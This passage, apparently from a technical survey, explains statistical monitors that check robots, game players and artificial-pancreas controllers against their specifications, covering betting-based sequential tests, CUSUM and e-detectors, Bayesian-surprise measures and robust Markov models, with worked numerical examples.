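Suppose the robot's monitor divides its wealth equally among slowing probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1. If the robot slows with probability 0.7, the bound rises from 37 junctions to about 48, but the monitor can now detect other deviations. For example, it will raise an alarm after 59 junctions if the robot always slows down.

The gamblers must keep separate accounts so that the one who is right soon dominates the total. In an appendix on repeated games, Gauthier and colleagues describe a version that instead averages the likelihood ratios at every step and multiplies the averages. This also limits false alarms, but it is equivalent to betting on one averaged policy. If the candidates for the robot are 0.8 and 1 with equal weight, their average is 0.9, which is the specification itself, so the wealth would stay at 1 whatever the robot did.

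A list of candidates also leaves gaps between and below its members. In the predator–prey game, the smallest true weight was 0.05 and the smallest candidate was 0.1. When deviations are small, betting on twice the true size produces almost no growth on average, and betting on more produces a loss. The good results at 0.05 would therefore not extend to much smaller deviations unless the monitor added smaller candidates.

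Johari and colleagues avoid a fixed list by spreading the starting wealth over a continuous range of alternatives. Their test will eventually detect any difference, however small, and its speed depends little on how the wealth is spread. In simulations, a spread that was wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and one that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled its length. A commercial A/B testing platform with thousands of clients adopted the method in January 2015.

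### Many agents at once

Gauthier and colleagues also study games in which the monitor has no written policy but knows the payoffs. It tests the hypothesis that the players are in equilibrium. For each player and each alternative action, the monitor computes X, the payoff the player received minus the payoff the alternative would have brought. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 − λX, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. In equilibrium, X is at least zero on average, so the bet does not increase the monitor's wealth on average.

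In simulations with players in equilibrium and an allowed false alarm rate of 20%, small bets (λ = 0.05) produced false alarms in 1% of 300 runs, and larger bets (λ = 0.4) did so in 15.3%. In the same game, the monitor detected real departures from equilibrium sooner with larger bets.

The number of bets grows quickly with the number of players. In one experiment, 20 players repeatedly play rock, paper, scissors, which requires 60 bets. Fifteen choose each move with equal probability, and five choose rock 60% of the time. If the monitor limits the chance of any false alarm to 20%, it needs an average of 2,025 rounds to detect the departure from equilibrium. If it limits only the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, it needs 1,248 rounds. If it uses the first 50 rounds to select the ten most suspicious bets and tests only those on later rounds, these averages fall to 1,438 and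 802.

The alarms mostly concern the fifteen players who choose their moves evenly. When others play too much rock, these players could gain by switching to paper, so they are no longer in equilibrium even though their own behaviour has not changed. A test of equilibrium can therefore detect that something in the group is wrong without identifying the agents responsible. A compliance test avoids this problem because it checks each agent against its own policy.

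### Deviations that begin late

In the example so far, the robot has deviated from the policy since its first junction. In practice, an agent is more likely to work properly for some time and then start to deviate, perhaps after a software update. The earlier good behaviour then delays the alarm.

While the robot follows its specification, the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116

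per junction. After 100 such junctions, it is about −11.6, which means the gambler has only about nine millionths of a unit left. If the robot then begins to slow with probability 0.7, the logarithm must climb by 11.6 to recover the losses and by another 4.6 to reach the threshold. At 0.154 per junction, this takes about 106 junctions instead of 30. After 1,000 compliant junctions, it takes about 787.

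The test still limits false alarms as guaranteed. But it checks whether the robot has deviated throughout the run, and the first part of the record is strong evidence that it has not.

### Restarting the evidence

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954 called the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM. Whenever the wealth falls below one unit, the monitor tops it up to one before the next bet. If Lₙ is the likelihood ratio for the nth action, the wealth is

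Mₙ = Lₙ · max(Mₙ₋₁, 1).

This is the same as starting a new gambler with one unit at every step and following whichever gambler is richest. The gambler who starts when a deviation begins has no earlier losses. The delay is therefore no longer than if the run had started there, so at a threshold of 100 the robot's bound is again 37 junctions.

Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) proposed simple rules for detecting such changes. These rules are close to optimal when false alarms must be very rare. The usual measure of speed is the average detection delay after the worst possible history. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that when the behaviour before and after the change is known, CUSUM has the shortest such delay of any procedure with the same average time to a false alarm.

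Another method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up the wealth of all the gamblers instead of following the richest. Its formula is Mₙ = Lₙ · (Mₙ₋₁ + 1). Shin and colleagues generalize both methods with the e-detector. This is any running measure of evidence whose expected value, if no change has occurred, is at most the expected number of steps taken, whatever rule decides when to stop. The gamblers can place any fair bets, so the monitor does not need exact probabilities for behaviour before or after the change.

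Their main example is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. The data are the team's score minus its opponent's in each game from the 2010–11 season through 2017–18. The starting hypothesis is that the average difference is −1 or lower, and the monitor tests for a rise above +1. The method assumes only that no difference exceeds 80 points. It detects an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A monitor could use the same approach for an agent whose specification limits only an average, such as average energy use per task.

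### Two kinds of guarantee

Restarting weakens the monitor's guarantee against false alarms. If the robot is sound, a single gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. But if a new gambler starts at every junction, one of them will eventually reach 100 by luck, because it takes only five fast passes in a row and a sound robot will sooner or later produce them.

An e-detector guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm. If the threshold is 1/α, this average is at least 1/α steps, because the evidence at the alarm is at least 1/α and, by the definition of an e-detector, its expected value is at most the expected number of steps up to the alarm.

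A threshold of 100 gives only a weak guarantee against false alarms. With it, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure would raise a false alarm for the robot after an average of between 100 and 303 junctions, or every day or two if the robot passes 200 junctions a day. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 junctions, or 50 days, requires a threshold of 10,000, which raises the detection delay to about 60 junctions.

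A monitor can restart the evidence and still limit false alarms over the whole run. Shin and colleagues point out that the gamblers can start with less than one unit each, as long as their starting amounts add up to no more than one. Suppose the gambler who starts at junction j receives 1/(j(j + 1)) of a unit. These amounts add up to one over an infinite run, so Ville's inequality applies to the total, and a threshold of 100 again limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%. However, because later gamblers start with less, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time at which the deviation begins.

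The table below compares the three approaches for a robot that complies for different periods and then starts to slow with probability 0.7. The figures leave out the overshoot, which adds at most seven junctions.

| Compliant junctions before the deviation | Single gambler, threshold 100 | CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | Restarts with shrinking stakes, threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 34 |
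| 100 | 106 | 60 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 787 | 60 | 120 |
| False-alarm guarantee | at most 1% over the whole run | at least 10,000 junctions on average | at most 1% over the whole run |

The choice depends mainly on what happens after a false alarm. If a technician only has to look at the robot for a few minutes, one false alarm every 50 days is acceptable, and CUSUM detects a deviation sooner once the robot has been working properly for a while. If an alarm shuts down the plant, the operator may prefer a 99% chance of never having a false one, even though the delay after 1,000 junctions is twice as long.

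## How does a surprise-based monitor compare sensor readings with optimal behaviour?

The tests in the previous two sections mostly require a written probability for each action, which many machines lack. An artificial pancreas, for example, combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that sets the pump's rate for a person with type 1 diabetes. It should keep blood glucose in a safe range, but this goal does not specify how much glucose should fall in the next six minutes, or how much that fall should vary. Avila and Martínez (2014), in *Behavior monitoring under uncertainty using Bayesian surprise and optimal action selection*, compute the missing probabilities from the goal. They model how glucose would change under the best possible control, fit a second model to the changes that the sensor reports, and measure the difference between the two models with a KL divergence.

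### From costs to probabilities

The method rests on a class of problems known as linearly solvable Markov decision processes. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, shows that the optimal probabilities in such a problem follow from a short formula. Instead of choosing among actions, Todorov's agent chooses the probabilities of the next states directly. If the agent does nothing, the system moves from state x to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x), which Todorov calls the passive dynamics. The agent replaces these probabilities with its own, u(x′ | x), and pays a cost at each step:

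cost = q(x) + KL(u‖p).

The state cost q(x) can be any number expressing how undesirable the state is. The KL term penalises the agent more the further it pushes the system from its passive behaviour. The agent may not use transitions that are impossible under the passive dynamics, so it cannot simply jump to its goal.

Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x onwards. Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is high where future costs are low. The agent has to minimize the control charge plus the expected future cost, and these combine into a single sum over the next states:

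Σ u(x′ | x) · log [ u(x′ | x) / ( p(x′ | x) z(x′) ) ].

This would be a KL divergence if the products p(x′ | x) z(x′) added up to 1. Dividing each product by their total, G(x), gives a proper probability distribution:

u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / G(x).

The sum above then equals −log G(x) + KL(u‖u*). The agent cannot influence the first term, and the second has its minimum, zero, when u equals u*. The optimal probability of a transition is therefore proportional to its passive probability times the desirability of the state it leads to.

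The desirabilities satisfy z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · G(x). Since G is a weighted sum of desirabilities, these equations form a linear system, and a computer can solve it without searching over actions.

The optimal behaviour in such a problem is usually random, so the solution already specifies behaviour as probabilities. In Todorov's simplest example, the passive dynamics are a fair coin, heads costs 1 and tails costs nothing. The optimal agent biases the coin so that it shows heads 27% of the time. Ruling out heads altogether would give a control cost of about 0.69, whereas the optimal bias has a total cost of 0.38.

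### A two-state example

Suppose glucose is either high or on target, and an episode ends when it reaches the target. Without control, high glucose is equally likely to stay high or reach the target in the next period. Let the desirability be 0.25 for high glucose and 1 for the target. Multiplying each chance by the desirability of the resulting state gives 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for staying high and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for reaching the target. These products add up to 0.625, so under optimal control, the chance of reaching the target is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

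Now suppose that a monitored controller reaches the target only half the time. The KL divergence of its behaviour from the optimum is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22.

As in the previous section, this is the average evidence per transition. Given both probabilities, a sequential test with a threshold of 100 would need about 21 transitions from high glucose, ignoring overshoot.

The divergence that makes a deviation detectable also measures its cost, which is an advantage of the method. The derivation in Todorov's supplementary notes implies that KL(u‖u*) is exactly the extra expected cost of following u for one step and acting optimally afterwards. A controller that never improves incurs this extra cost at every step. The one in the example spends two periods at high glucose on average, so its total cost is about 0.45 above the optimum.

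Avila and Martínez instead treat the divergence as an approximation to the difference in immediate cost. This approximation fails even in this small example. The deviating controller exerts no control, so its immediate cost is 0.19 lower than the optimal controller's. Its losses come later, because the patient's glucose stays high for longer.

The divergence also doesn't show whether a controller reaches the target more or less often than the optimal one. A controller that reached the target every time would have a divergence of ln(1/0.8), also 0.22, so the monitor would flag it as strongly as the controller that fails half the time. Under Todorov's costs, each period at high glucose adds the same extra cost for both controllers. But the controller that always succeeds has only one such period, so its total cost is about 0.22 above the optimum instead of 0.45. Whether a doctor would object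 to that controller depends on what the control charge stands for, which might be the risk of pushing glucose too low or might only be a device to make the equations linear.

According to Todorov, the most significant restriction on problems of this kind is that the noise and the controls must be able to cause the same transitions. An artificial pancreas fits this requirement poorly because a meal raises glucose directly, while the pump can act only through insulin, which takes time to work.

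In their conference paper on the simulated car, Avila and Martinez use Todorov's method unchanged, dividing position and velocity into a 101-by-101 grid and computing z at every point. For the artificial pancreas, the 2014 journal article also measures departure by KL divergence but obtains the optimal policy by reinforcement learning. The learning program tries insulin doses on a simulated patient, models how glucose responds and what each state will cost, and revises the policy until successive versions hardly differ. The resulting policy is therefore optimal for that simulated patient and cost function.

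### Two meanings of "Bayesian surprise"

Avila and Martínez call their measure Bayesian surprise, but the term usually refers to how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. In the usual sense, the observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability, updates it with Bayes' theorem when data arrive, and computes the KL divergence between the old and new beliefs. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sorts them into four groups, one of which measures this change in beliefs. Definitions in the other three groups measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, measure the probability that the environment has changed, or take account of the observer's confidence.

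Avila and Martínez illustrate this usual sense of surprise with a patient whose glucose may be low, normal or high. The observer thinks normal is by far the most likely. Any exact reading in the normal range is improbable because the sensor can show so many values, but it is not surprising because it barely changes the observer's beliefs. A series of readings above 10 mmol/L is very surprising because it shifts belief towards high glucose.

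The monitor's "prior" is the model of optimal behaviour. Its "posterior" is a separate model of the observed behaviour, not the prior updated with Bayes' theorem. The divergence between the two models measures how far the agent is from its specification, whereas the divergence in a Bayesian update measures how much an observer has just learned.

The two measures give different results when a deviation lasts. Suppose the controller in the two-state example has reached the target in 500 of 1,000 transitions. For an observer who has learned from all of them, the next transition will produce a divergence between old and new beliefs of only about 0.0005, while the divergence from the optimum is still 0.22. A monitor that measures changes of belief can therefore respond less and less to a fault as it continues.

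The researchers' first version, from 2012, used the change-of-belief measure. In *Continuous Performance Monitoring of a Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System using Bayesian Surprise*, Ávila and Martínez simulated a patient for one day under an optimal controller and then switched to an ordinary one, which raised surprise. In another test, they halved the carbohydrate in every meal. Glucose and insulin both fell, but surprise barely changed. Surprise rose when they retuned the controller or capped the insulin dose. This pattern is desirable because people often eat less than usual, but it does not show that the later measure would also ignore small meals.

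### Estimating surprise from a few readings

In the two-state example, the monitor can count transitions. Real glucose readings vary continuously, so the same state may never recur, and the monitor needs a model that can learn from similar states. Avila and Martínez use Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown values of a function as jointly normal and assume that similar inputs have similar outputs. From a small set of examples, a Gaussian process predicts an average value for a new input and a standard deviation for its uncertainty.

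Here the monitor uses two Gaussian processes to predict how the state will change by the next reading, one under optimal control and the other under the observed controller. It keeps refitting the second to recent data. The inputs to each are the current glucose reading, the previous insulin rate and the controller's change to that rate. At each step, the monitor finds the action that the observed controller takes and the action that the optimal controller would take in the same situation.

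Avila and Martínez define two measures of surprise on these predictions. The stepwise measure compares one pair of predictions at a time. If the specified change has mean m and standard deviation s, and the observed change has mean m′ and standard deviation s′, it is

ln(s′/s) + [ s² + (m − m′)² ] / (2s′²) − 1/2.

Suppose glucose should fall by 0.2 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the model of the observed behaviour predicts no change, with the same standard deviation. The stepwise surprise is 2.0. If the observed standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the behaviour is worse because both its mean and its standard deviation now differ from the optimal ones, yet the surprise drops to 1.2.

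This happens because the formula takes the divergence between the observed model and the specification in the opposite order from the two-state example. It averages over what should have happened, and a very broad observed distribution still gives some probability to all of that. With the order reversed, the surprise in the noisy case would be 12.4. The article's notation suggests this reversed order, so a monitor built from the notation would react very differently to erratic behaviour from one built from the formula.

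The stepwise measure fluctuates strongly from one reading to the next, which makes a gradual decline hard to see, so Avila and Martínez add a "robust" measure that compares whole sequences. They adapt it from twin Gaussian processes, a technique that Bo and Sminchisescu published in 2010 for predicting several related outputs together.

To compute the robust measure, the monitor builds a W-by-W matrix of the similarities between the last W changes in state. Each similarity is close to 1 if the two changes are nearly equal and close to 0 if they are very different. The monitor builds a second matrix from the W changes that the optimal model predicts, treats each matrix as the covariance of a normal distribution with mean zero, and computes the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second. A window of 20 changes contains 190 pairs, so even a short window captures the pattern of changes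 in fair detail.

For example, a window might contain only two changes, which should have a similarity of 0.9 under optimal control but have an observed similarity of 0.1. If the model adds 0.1 to the diagonal of each matrix to allow for noise, the divergence is 1.25. It would be zero if both pairs had the same similarity.

Because the matrices contain only differences between changes, they can miss a fault that shifts every change by the same amount. If a fault adds 0.1 mmol/L to every change, glucose is 2 mmol/L too high after 20 readings, or two hours. But the changes still differ from one another by the same amounts, so once the fault has filled the window, the observed matrix is identical to the one without the fault. As glucose climbed, the optimal model would probably start to predict stronger corrections, and the observed and predicted matrices would then diverge. The stepwise measure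 compares averages and can react to such a shift straight away, which is a good reason to run both measures.

### How long should the window be?

Avila and Martínez try windows of 10, 20 and 30 readings. Longer windows give smoother curves but respond less to a new disturbance. In the two-state example, even a perfect controller will not always reach the target in exactly 80% of a limited number of transitions, so surprise computed from a short record is usually above zero. The next table shows how often a window's surprise reaches 0.22 when it is computed from the observed share of transitions that reach the target.

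| Transitions in the window | Optimal controller (0.8) | Deviating controller (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% of windows | 62% of windows |
| 30 | 0.15% of windows | 57% of windows |

The longer window detects the deviation about as often as the shorter one and is wrong almost a hundred times less often. However, it needs 30 transitions, and after a fault begins it contains a mix of good and bad behaviour until the older data drop out.

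In the car experiment, Avila and Martinez use a window of 30 transitions and refit the model of observed behaviour to the last 50. When they raise the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, the robust surprise rises clearly each time, although the policy has not changed.

### Which readings should the model learn from?

The model of observed behaviour has to keep learning to reflect how the controller currently works. But most new readings repeat what the model already contains, and each one added slows the computation. Avila and Martínez therefore keep a limited "dictionary" of examples, a technique known as sparsification.

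For each new example, the monitor computes how well a combination of the existing examples can reproduce it. The remaining error, δ, measures the example's novelty. If δ is above a threshold η, the monitor adds the example to the dictionary. Once the dictionary is full, each added example replaces the least relevant old one, based on novelty and age. In the artificial pancreas, the dictionary holds at most 30 examples and η is 0.5.

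If the dictionary holds one example and we ignore the noise term, δ equals 1 minus the square of the similarity between that example and a new one. A new example with a similarity of 0.95 has a δ of about 0.1, so the monitor discards it. If the similarity is 0.5, δ is 0.75 and the monitor adds the new example to the dictionary.

Avila and Martínez compare this method with a moving window of the last 30 states. They raise the simulated patient's variability fivefold halfway through the day. Surprise rises sooner with the dictionary than with the window, peaks when glucose becomes dangerously low and falls quickly when glucose returns to normal. The early rise is useful, but an operator who looked only at the latest value might take the fall to mean that the problem was over, and the article does not say that the patient's variability had also returned to normal.

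The published algorithm does not reject outliers (isolated readings so unusual that they are probably errors), although the article also presents sparsification as a way to do so. The algorithm has a lower limit on novelty but no upper limit. A wildly wrong sensor reading resembles nothing in the dictionary, so its δ is close to the maximum and the algorithm adds it at once. The reading may then distort the model until the monitor replaces it.

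Adding an upper limit would create the opposite problem. The first readings after a catheter blocks may also resemble nothing in the dictionary. A monitor that rejected them as outliers would continue to model the healthy pump, and surprise would stay low when an alarm is most valuable. A single odd reading is not enough to distinguish an outlier from a fault, so a safer design would keep rejected readings in a separate list and treat several in a row as evidence of a fault.

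Selecting examples by novelty also distorts the probabilities that the monitor is supposed to compare. Each example includes the outcome as well as the state and action, so the dictionary tends to keep one copy of a common outcome and one of a rare outcome. In the two-state example, it would record that high glucose sometimes reaches the target and sometimes does not, but not that the first happens four times as often. The estimated probability of reaching the target would then be 0.5, and an optimal controller would appear to have a surprise of 0.22. The bias towards unusual outcomes would be smaller with continuous data and a large dictionary, but it would remain.

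### Simulated faults in an artificial pancreas

The main experiments simulate one day in the life of a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats six meals containing 251 grams of carbohydrate in total. The sensor gives a reading every six minutes. A standard set of equations describes how the body absorbs glucose and responds to insulin, and random noise makes the patient less predictable. The healthy glucose range is 3 to 10 mmol/L.

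Avila and Martínez compare the learned optimal policy with two ordinary controllers. The first is a PID controller, which sets the insulin rate from the current distance between glucose and its target, the accumulated distance and how fast the distance is changing. The second combines similar calculations with safety rules, such as stopping insulin when glucose is too low, and fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp boundaries between glucose ranges with gradual ones. The specification assumes a variability of 0.10, an insulin sensitivity of 0.5, a sensor calibration error of 2% and a sensor lag of 5 minutes. The table lists the faults and other changes they introduce.

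| What changes | Normal value | Changed value | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's glucose variability | 0.10 | 0.50 | Ordinary control worsens quickly; optimal control stays in the healthy range |
| Patient's insulin sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.1 | Insulin lowers glucose less |
| Patient's insulin sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.9 | Ordinary control lets glucose fall too low; optimal control copes |
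| Sensor calibration error | 2% | 10% | Controller responds to inaccurate readings |
| Sensor lag | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | Controller responds to old glucose levels |
| Gain of the PID controller | 12 | 30 | Controller overreacts and glucose falls too low |
| Maximum dose of the fuzzy controller | No added limit | 4 units per hour | Glucose rises too high |
| Insulin that passes through the catheter | Full dose | About 20% less | Glucose reaches unacceptable levels |

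Surprise rose with the greater variability, both sensor errors, both badly tuned controllers and the blocked catheter. The robust measure showed the changes more clearly than the stepwise one. In a separate test with a window of 20 readings, surprise rose visibly when variability increased only from 0.10 to 0.15. However, the robust measure was uninformative for about the first two and a half hours of the day, until the dictionary held enough examples.

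These results show that the measure responds to many kinds of trouble, but not how well it would work as an alarm, because Avila and Martínez set no alarm threshold and report no false-alarm rates or detection delays. They judge the monitor by whether the surprise curve visibly rises after a fault whose timing they already know.

A threshold would be hard to choose. Surprise was above zero even when the patient was exactly as variable as the specification assumed, and an ordinary controller differs from the optimal one even when nothing has broken. The day has 240 readings, so if normal surprise exceeded the threshold at 1% of them, that would happen two or three times a day on average. The guarantee from Ville's inequality does not apply, because this surprise is an estimated distance between two models, not the wealth of a gambler who makes fair bets.

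One practical way to set the threshold would be to simulate many days without faults, record the highest surprise on each day, and choose a value that only one day in 100 exceeds. The patient could then expect three or four false alarms a year if real days resemble the simulated ones.

That condition is the main thing the simulations leave untested. Avila and Martínez say clinical trials are still pending. The experiments used a simulator to train the optimal policy and a simulated patient to test the monitor, so they do not include the ways a real body differs from the equations. Most of the faults are also large and sudden. A catheter that blocks gradually would be a harder test, because the monitor would have to distinguish a slow decline from ordinary variation between meals.

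Avila and Martínez consider the most important weakness to be another assumption, that the way the environment responds to the agent does not change over time. They mention it mainly because it excludes settings with several agents that adapt to one another. It also matters for patients, because physical activity can change how strongly insulin works, and an increase in insulin sensitivity is one of the disturbances in their table. A patient who goes for a long run might therefore set off the monitor even though every part of the device is working.

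### Can surprise identify the cause?

Surprise is a single number, and different faults can produce the same value. Low insulin sensitivity is a change in the patient, a blocked catheter is a broken part, and a dose limit that is too strict is a mistake in the control program, but all three leave the patient with too little effective insulin. In the two-state example, each would lower the chance of reaching the target. If each lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5, the surprise would be 0.22 in every case.

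An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives a numerical example of this confusion. In *Anomaly Detection in the Artificial Pancreas*, Avila and Martínez (2013) adapted the Clarke error grid, which doctors use to judge whether errors in a glucose meter would lead to the wrong treatment. The grid counts readings within 20% of a reference value as accurate, larger errors that would not lead to the wrong treatment as benign, and the rest as inaccurate. The reference is usually a blood test, but the researchers instead used the glucose level they predicted for optimal control. They then varied the patient and the sensor in one-day simulations.

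| Patient variability | Calibration error | Sensor lag | Accurate | Benign | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2% | 5 minutes | 57.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 20 minutes | 53.5% | 46.5% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 5 minutes | 32.1% | 67.9% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 20 minutes | 29.6% | 70.4% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 5 minutes | 36.6% | 61.4% | 2% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 20 minutes | 14.1% | 78.7% | 7.2% |

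A badly calibrated sensor on a steady patient gives 32.1% accurate readings, and a good sensor on a highly variable patient gives 36.6%. An operator who saw a figure of about 35% could not tell whether the cause was the sensor's calibration or the patient's variability. The share of inaccurate readings helps a little, but 2% of a day's 240 readings is only about five. The longer sensor lag lowers the share of accurate readings by only four points for the steady patient, although a controller using readings 20 minutes old is at a serious disadvantage after a meal.

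Even when the sensor and the patient are in their normal condition, 42.5% of readings fall outside the accurate zone. Much of the distance between a reading and its optimal prediction is therefore ordinary variation, so a monitor has to compare that distance with what is normal for the device rather than with a perfect score.

The 2014 monitor has no independent measurement to distinguish these cases. It reads glucose from the same sensor as the controller, so a sensor error affects both the agent's behaviour and the monitor's assessment of it. A second glucose test or a flow meter on the pump would provide an independent measurement.

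### Predicting several steps ahead

The monitors described so far compare the latest change, or a window of past changes, with what the optimal policy would have done. *An active inference approach to on-line agent monitoring in safety-critical systems* (Martinez and Avila, 2015) describes a monitor that first simulates the future. The paper again uses Todorov's method for the specification and an artificial pancreas as the example. It treats optimal behaviour as the monitor's prior belief about what will happen. While the agent works, the monitor simulates the agent's future actions over a rolling horizon, predicting a number of steps ahead, moving forward with the agent and predicting again. It then uses twin Gaussian processes and a sliding window to compare the actual sequence of state changes with the predicted one. *A grid-based tool for optimal performance monitoring of a glycemic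 regulator* (Martinez and Avila, 2015) describes a related tool that combines Todorov's method with the error grid.

In the two-state example, a longer prediction can make a deviating controller easier to distinguish from an optimal one. Under optimal control, glucose that is high now has a 20% chance of being high after one period and a 0.8% chance of staying high for three. For the controller that reaches the target half the time, these chances are 50% and 12.5%. One more period of high glucose is therefore only 2.5 times as probable under the deviating controller, while three in a row are almost 16 times as probable. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of single steps would give the same figure, but predicting the whole sequence produces a specific prediction before the data arrive, such as that glucose should be back on target within half an hour.

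Such an expectation depends on events that the monitor cannot foresee. If the patient eats an unplanned snack ten minutes into the half hour, glucose will stay high even under the best controller. The further ahead the monitor predicts, the more such events can occur, and the broader its predictions have to be to avoid false alarms.

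## What can a monitor conclude when the specification is itself uncertain?

The tests so far mostly compare an agent with exact probabilities that a designer wrote down or a program computed. Often nobody knows the exact values, so engineers estimate them from recorded runs. An estimate from limited data is almost never exactly right, and a monitor that treats it as exact will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing has changed since the runs were recorded.

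### Why an exact model learned from data fails

Suppose engineers watch an inspection robot that is working correctly at 100 junctions. The robot slows down with probability 0.9, but by chance it does so 87 times, and they write 0.87 into the specification. Such a count is typically off by about three. The KL divergence of the robot's behaviour from the specification is small, at 0.0043 per junction. Even so, a monitor that bets on 0.9 with a threshold of 100 will raise an alarm after about 1,080 junctions, which is less than six days at 200 junctions a day.

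Estimating the model from more data only postpones the alarm. When engineers estimate one probability from n observations, the typical divergence is about 1/(2n), so the alarm comes after roughly 2n · ln 100 observations, about nine times as many as they used for the estimate. With an estimate from 10,000 junctions, the alarm would typically come after about 92,000 monitored junctions. Kurečka and colleagues therefore consider monitoring a single learned model uninformative, because it is nearly certain beforehand that the monitor should raise an alarm.

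### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A robust model gives a set of allowed distributions for the next observation after each possible history. In the simplest kind, an interval model, each outcome's probability has a lower and an upper bound. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines the corresponding interval Markov decision process, in which the probabilities chosen within the bounds must add up to 1. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) presents a method for learning robust models for monitors.

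An alarm against a robust model is evidence that the true probabilities lay outside the allowed set at some point in the run. If they stay inside the set throughout, the chance of an alarm is at most α, however long the run lasts. The monitor does not need to identify the true distribution within the set, and that distribution may change at every step.

This guarantee assumes the range is correct, but a range learned from data can be wrong. If the robot had slowed at 90 of the 100 junctions, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.84 to 0.96. About one such interval in twenty misses the true rate, so with α = 0.01 the total chance of an alarm about an unchanged robot could be as high as 6%. If a model has a separate 95% interval for each of 1,000 transitions, about 50 intervals will miss. To cover all the true values at once, the engineers have to widen every interval.

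### Bets that are fair for every allowed model

Against a robust model, a bet is fair only if its expected payoff is at most one under every allowed distribution.

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses to move left or right at each step along a line of cells. According to the model, it reaches the intended cell with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips one cell the other way. The robust model allows success probabilities from 0.65 to 0.85. In reality, a wind adds 0.2 to the probability of moving right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the allowed range.

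For a move to the right, the researchers consider a bet that multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the agent slips. The expected payoff is highest at the top of the range, where it is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the bet is fair for the whole range. With the wind, the average growth of log wealth per move is

0.95 · ln 1.1 + 0.05 · ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045.

At α = 0.01, the monitor needs about 103 moves to the right to raise an alarm. With the best possible bet, it needs about 91 moves. That bet divides the true probabilities by those of the nearest allowed distribution, which gives payoffs of 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33.

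A high expected payoff is not enough. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair and has an expected payoff of 1.12 with the wind, but it loses everything at the first slip.

### When betting is enough

The earlier theorem, that some betting monitor is at least as fast as any other valid monitor on every record, holds for all polytopic models. A model is polytopic if the allowed distributions after each history are all the mixtures of some finite list of distributions. Interval models are polytopic.

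The result is not obvious, because betting fails for some other uncertain hypotheses. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin's tosses are independent and its bias is unknown. A bet on the next toss would have to be fair for biases arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1, so it could return at most the amount staked, whichever side came up, and the gambler's wealth could never grow. Yet a hundred tosses that alternate between heads and tails would be overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis. A more general method, the e-process, can use this evidence. In effect, it runs a separate gambler against each possible bias and measures the evidence by the lowest wealth among them.

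Polytopic robust models avoid the problem because they allow a process to switch from one allowed pattern to another. For the same reason, an interval specification that allows the robot to slow down with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 also allows that probability to vary over time within the range.

### What information should the bets use?

The best bets depend on the true probabilities, which the monitor has to learn during the run. Kurečka and colleagues show that how fast the monitor learns depends heavily on its features, the facts about each step that it uses to choose its bets.

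A transition-wise monitor estimates a separate probability for each combination of state, action and next state. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (Sethi, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for deciding whether an unknown but fixed set of transition probabilities belongs to an allowed set. As the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, no valid test has a shorter average delay, to first order. On a line of 13 cells, however, a transition-wise monitor must estimate 26 success rates, one for each cell and direction, even though the wind is the same everywhere.

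A scoring-rule monitor instead pools all the steps. Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, score each prediction by how well it matched the outcome. One of their scores is the Brier score,

B = Σₓ [ predicted probability of x − (1 if x happened, otherwise 0) ]²,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and lower scores are better. They assume that every model is wrong to some degree, so their monitor estimates a model's average expected score instead of testing whether the model is true. Kurečka and colleagues turned this method into a test for robust models.

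The next table shows the average number of steps to an alarm on the 13-cell line at α = 0.05, when the agent chooses left 90% of the time.

| What the monitor uses to choose its bets | With the best fixed settings | When it has to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 130 | – |
| Cell, action and next cell | – | 2,100 |
| Predicted probabilities only, through the Brier score | 650 | 1,200 |
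| Predicted probabilities and coordinates | 175 | 350 |

Coordinates work well because the monitor can learn one fact, that the agent ends up on the right more often than predicted, and apply it in every cell.

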